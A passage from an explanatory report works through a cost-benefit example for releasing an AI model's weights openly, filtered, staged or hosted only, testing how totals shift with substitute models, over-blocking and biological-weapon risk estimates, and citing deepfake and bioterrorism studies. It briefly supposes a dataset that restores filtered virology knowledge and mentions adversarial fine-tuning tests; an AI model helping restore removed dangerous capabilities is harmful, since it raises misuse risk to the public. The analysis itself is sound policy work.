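Here *μ* is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, *λ* is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the stage in years. With Commey's illustrative starting rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, a one-year stage succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders are slow (0.5) and attackers quick (4), the chance of success falls to 11%, and extending the stage barely raises it.

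### Changing one input at a time

The next table shows the totals, in millions of dollars, when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Option | Original | Equivalent open model after three months | Filtered biology is cheap to restore | Filter removes twice as much useful material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, unfiltered | 1,000 | **125** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Open, filtered | **485** | 148 | 1,045 | 685 |
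| Staged | 555 | 168 | **555** | **555** |
| Hosted only | 590 | 293 | 590 | 590 |

If an equally capable, unfiltered model becomes public after three months, misusers can use that instead, so *s* falls to zero from then on. Open, unfiltered release then adds harm for 3 months instead of 24, and the total added harm falls to an eighth of the original figure.

Legitimate users can switch too, but perhaps not as easily. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, which a small hospital won't have. The example assumes that users of a filtered or hosted model keep losing value, but at half the earlier rate. The filtered model's total then consists of $36 million of harm, plus lost value of $25 million in the first three months and $87 million afterwards.

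This turns the worst option into the best one if the equivalent appears within about four months. Commey reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument: withholding a model delays only people who can't get a substitute, and those people may be the defenders.

However, the staged total assumes the company waits the full year. If it published its weights as soon as the equivalent appeared, the total would be $74 million, the lowest of all. A developer that can't predict its competitors has good reason to set conditions for the next stage instead of a fixed date.

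Suppose somebody publishes a small dataset that restores most of the missing virology, as retraining partly did for Evo 2. An attacker's chance with the filtered model rises from 0.2 to 0.9 in a million, and the harm from biological weapons rises from $160 million to $720 million. The filtered release then drops from first place to last. Honest virologists could also use the dataset, but even if legitimate users recovered the whole $200 million, the total would still be $845 million.

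The filtered release remains the better option only while the attacker's chance of success is below about 0.29 in a million. A developer can look for signs that the chance is higher by fine-tuning its own model for misuse before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, this included training the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. Such a test measures what the model can do, but the developer still has to guess how many people would succeed in misusing it.

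**A clumsier filter.** If the filter removes twice as much useful material, its cost rises to $400 million and staging becomes the best option. Staging overtakes filtering at $270 million, so the company needs a fairly good estimate of over-blocking. At the doubled cost, the nudity filter costs $100 million and prevents $75 million of harm, so the company should drop it. The biology filter costs $300 million and prevents $640 million of harm, so it is still worth having. Dropping only the nudity filter reduces the filtered release's total to $660 million, which is still more than staging's total.

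Commey tested four similar release policies on 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with removable safeguards came out best in 44% of the combinations, early access for defenders in 31%, permanently restricted access in 18% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares aren't the probabilities that each policy is best. When Commey allowed the inputs to vary more widely, the share for permanently restricted access rose to 32%.

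### What the calculation leaves out

A total of harms and benefits doesn't show who is harmed. In the example, publishing the unfiltered weights adds 20,000 victims of fake nudes, but a large enough benefit to other people would outweigh that harm in the total. Most of those victims would be women. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Some of the 50 were only named on pages advertising deepfake tools, but all eight members shown in live fake images were women.

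The damage can also extend beyond the person in the picture. Euronews (2026) describes a survey of more than 640 women in public roles, 6% of whom had been targeted with deepfakes or other manipulated images. The survey found that online attacks on such women were often meant to drive them out of public life. A price of $10,000 per victim doesn't include the effect on voters when a candidate withdraws.

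Measuring lost value in dollars has a similar problem, because it gives little weight to people who can't pay much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that communities in poorer regions could miss out on AI's benefits without open weights. A rural clinic that would pay $200 for a model counts for very little in the example, even if the model would help it treat hundreds of patients.

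The table also omits the concentration of power that comes with hosted access, but Commey's model allows for large losses from hosted systems, including political capture. Restricted access came out best 26% of the time with those losses set low and 13% with them set high.

Uncertainty about rare disasters is the biggest problem. If the harm from biological weapons were ten times as large under every option, hosted-only access would be best, costing $1.3 billion, while open, unfiltered release would cost $8.2 billion. If the harm were a tenth as large, open, unfiltered release would be best, costing $280 million. Hosted-only access becomes better than filtered release once the harm is about 2.3 times the original figure.

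Nobody can estimate the harm precisely. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, expected deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the second figure is 1,200 to 305,000.

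Safeguards might reduce the risk substantially. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts to suppose that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if companies also kept their weights private and protected their models against jailbreaks, and the law required screening of DNA orders. The question combined these measures, so the estimate doesn't show how much keeping weights private would contribute.

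A company could rerun the table with low, middle and high estimates of the biological risk to see whether one option is best in all three cases. In this example, none is. Anterola and colleagues put a dollar figure on hacking but decided that the evidence on biology was too limited to give a number.
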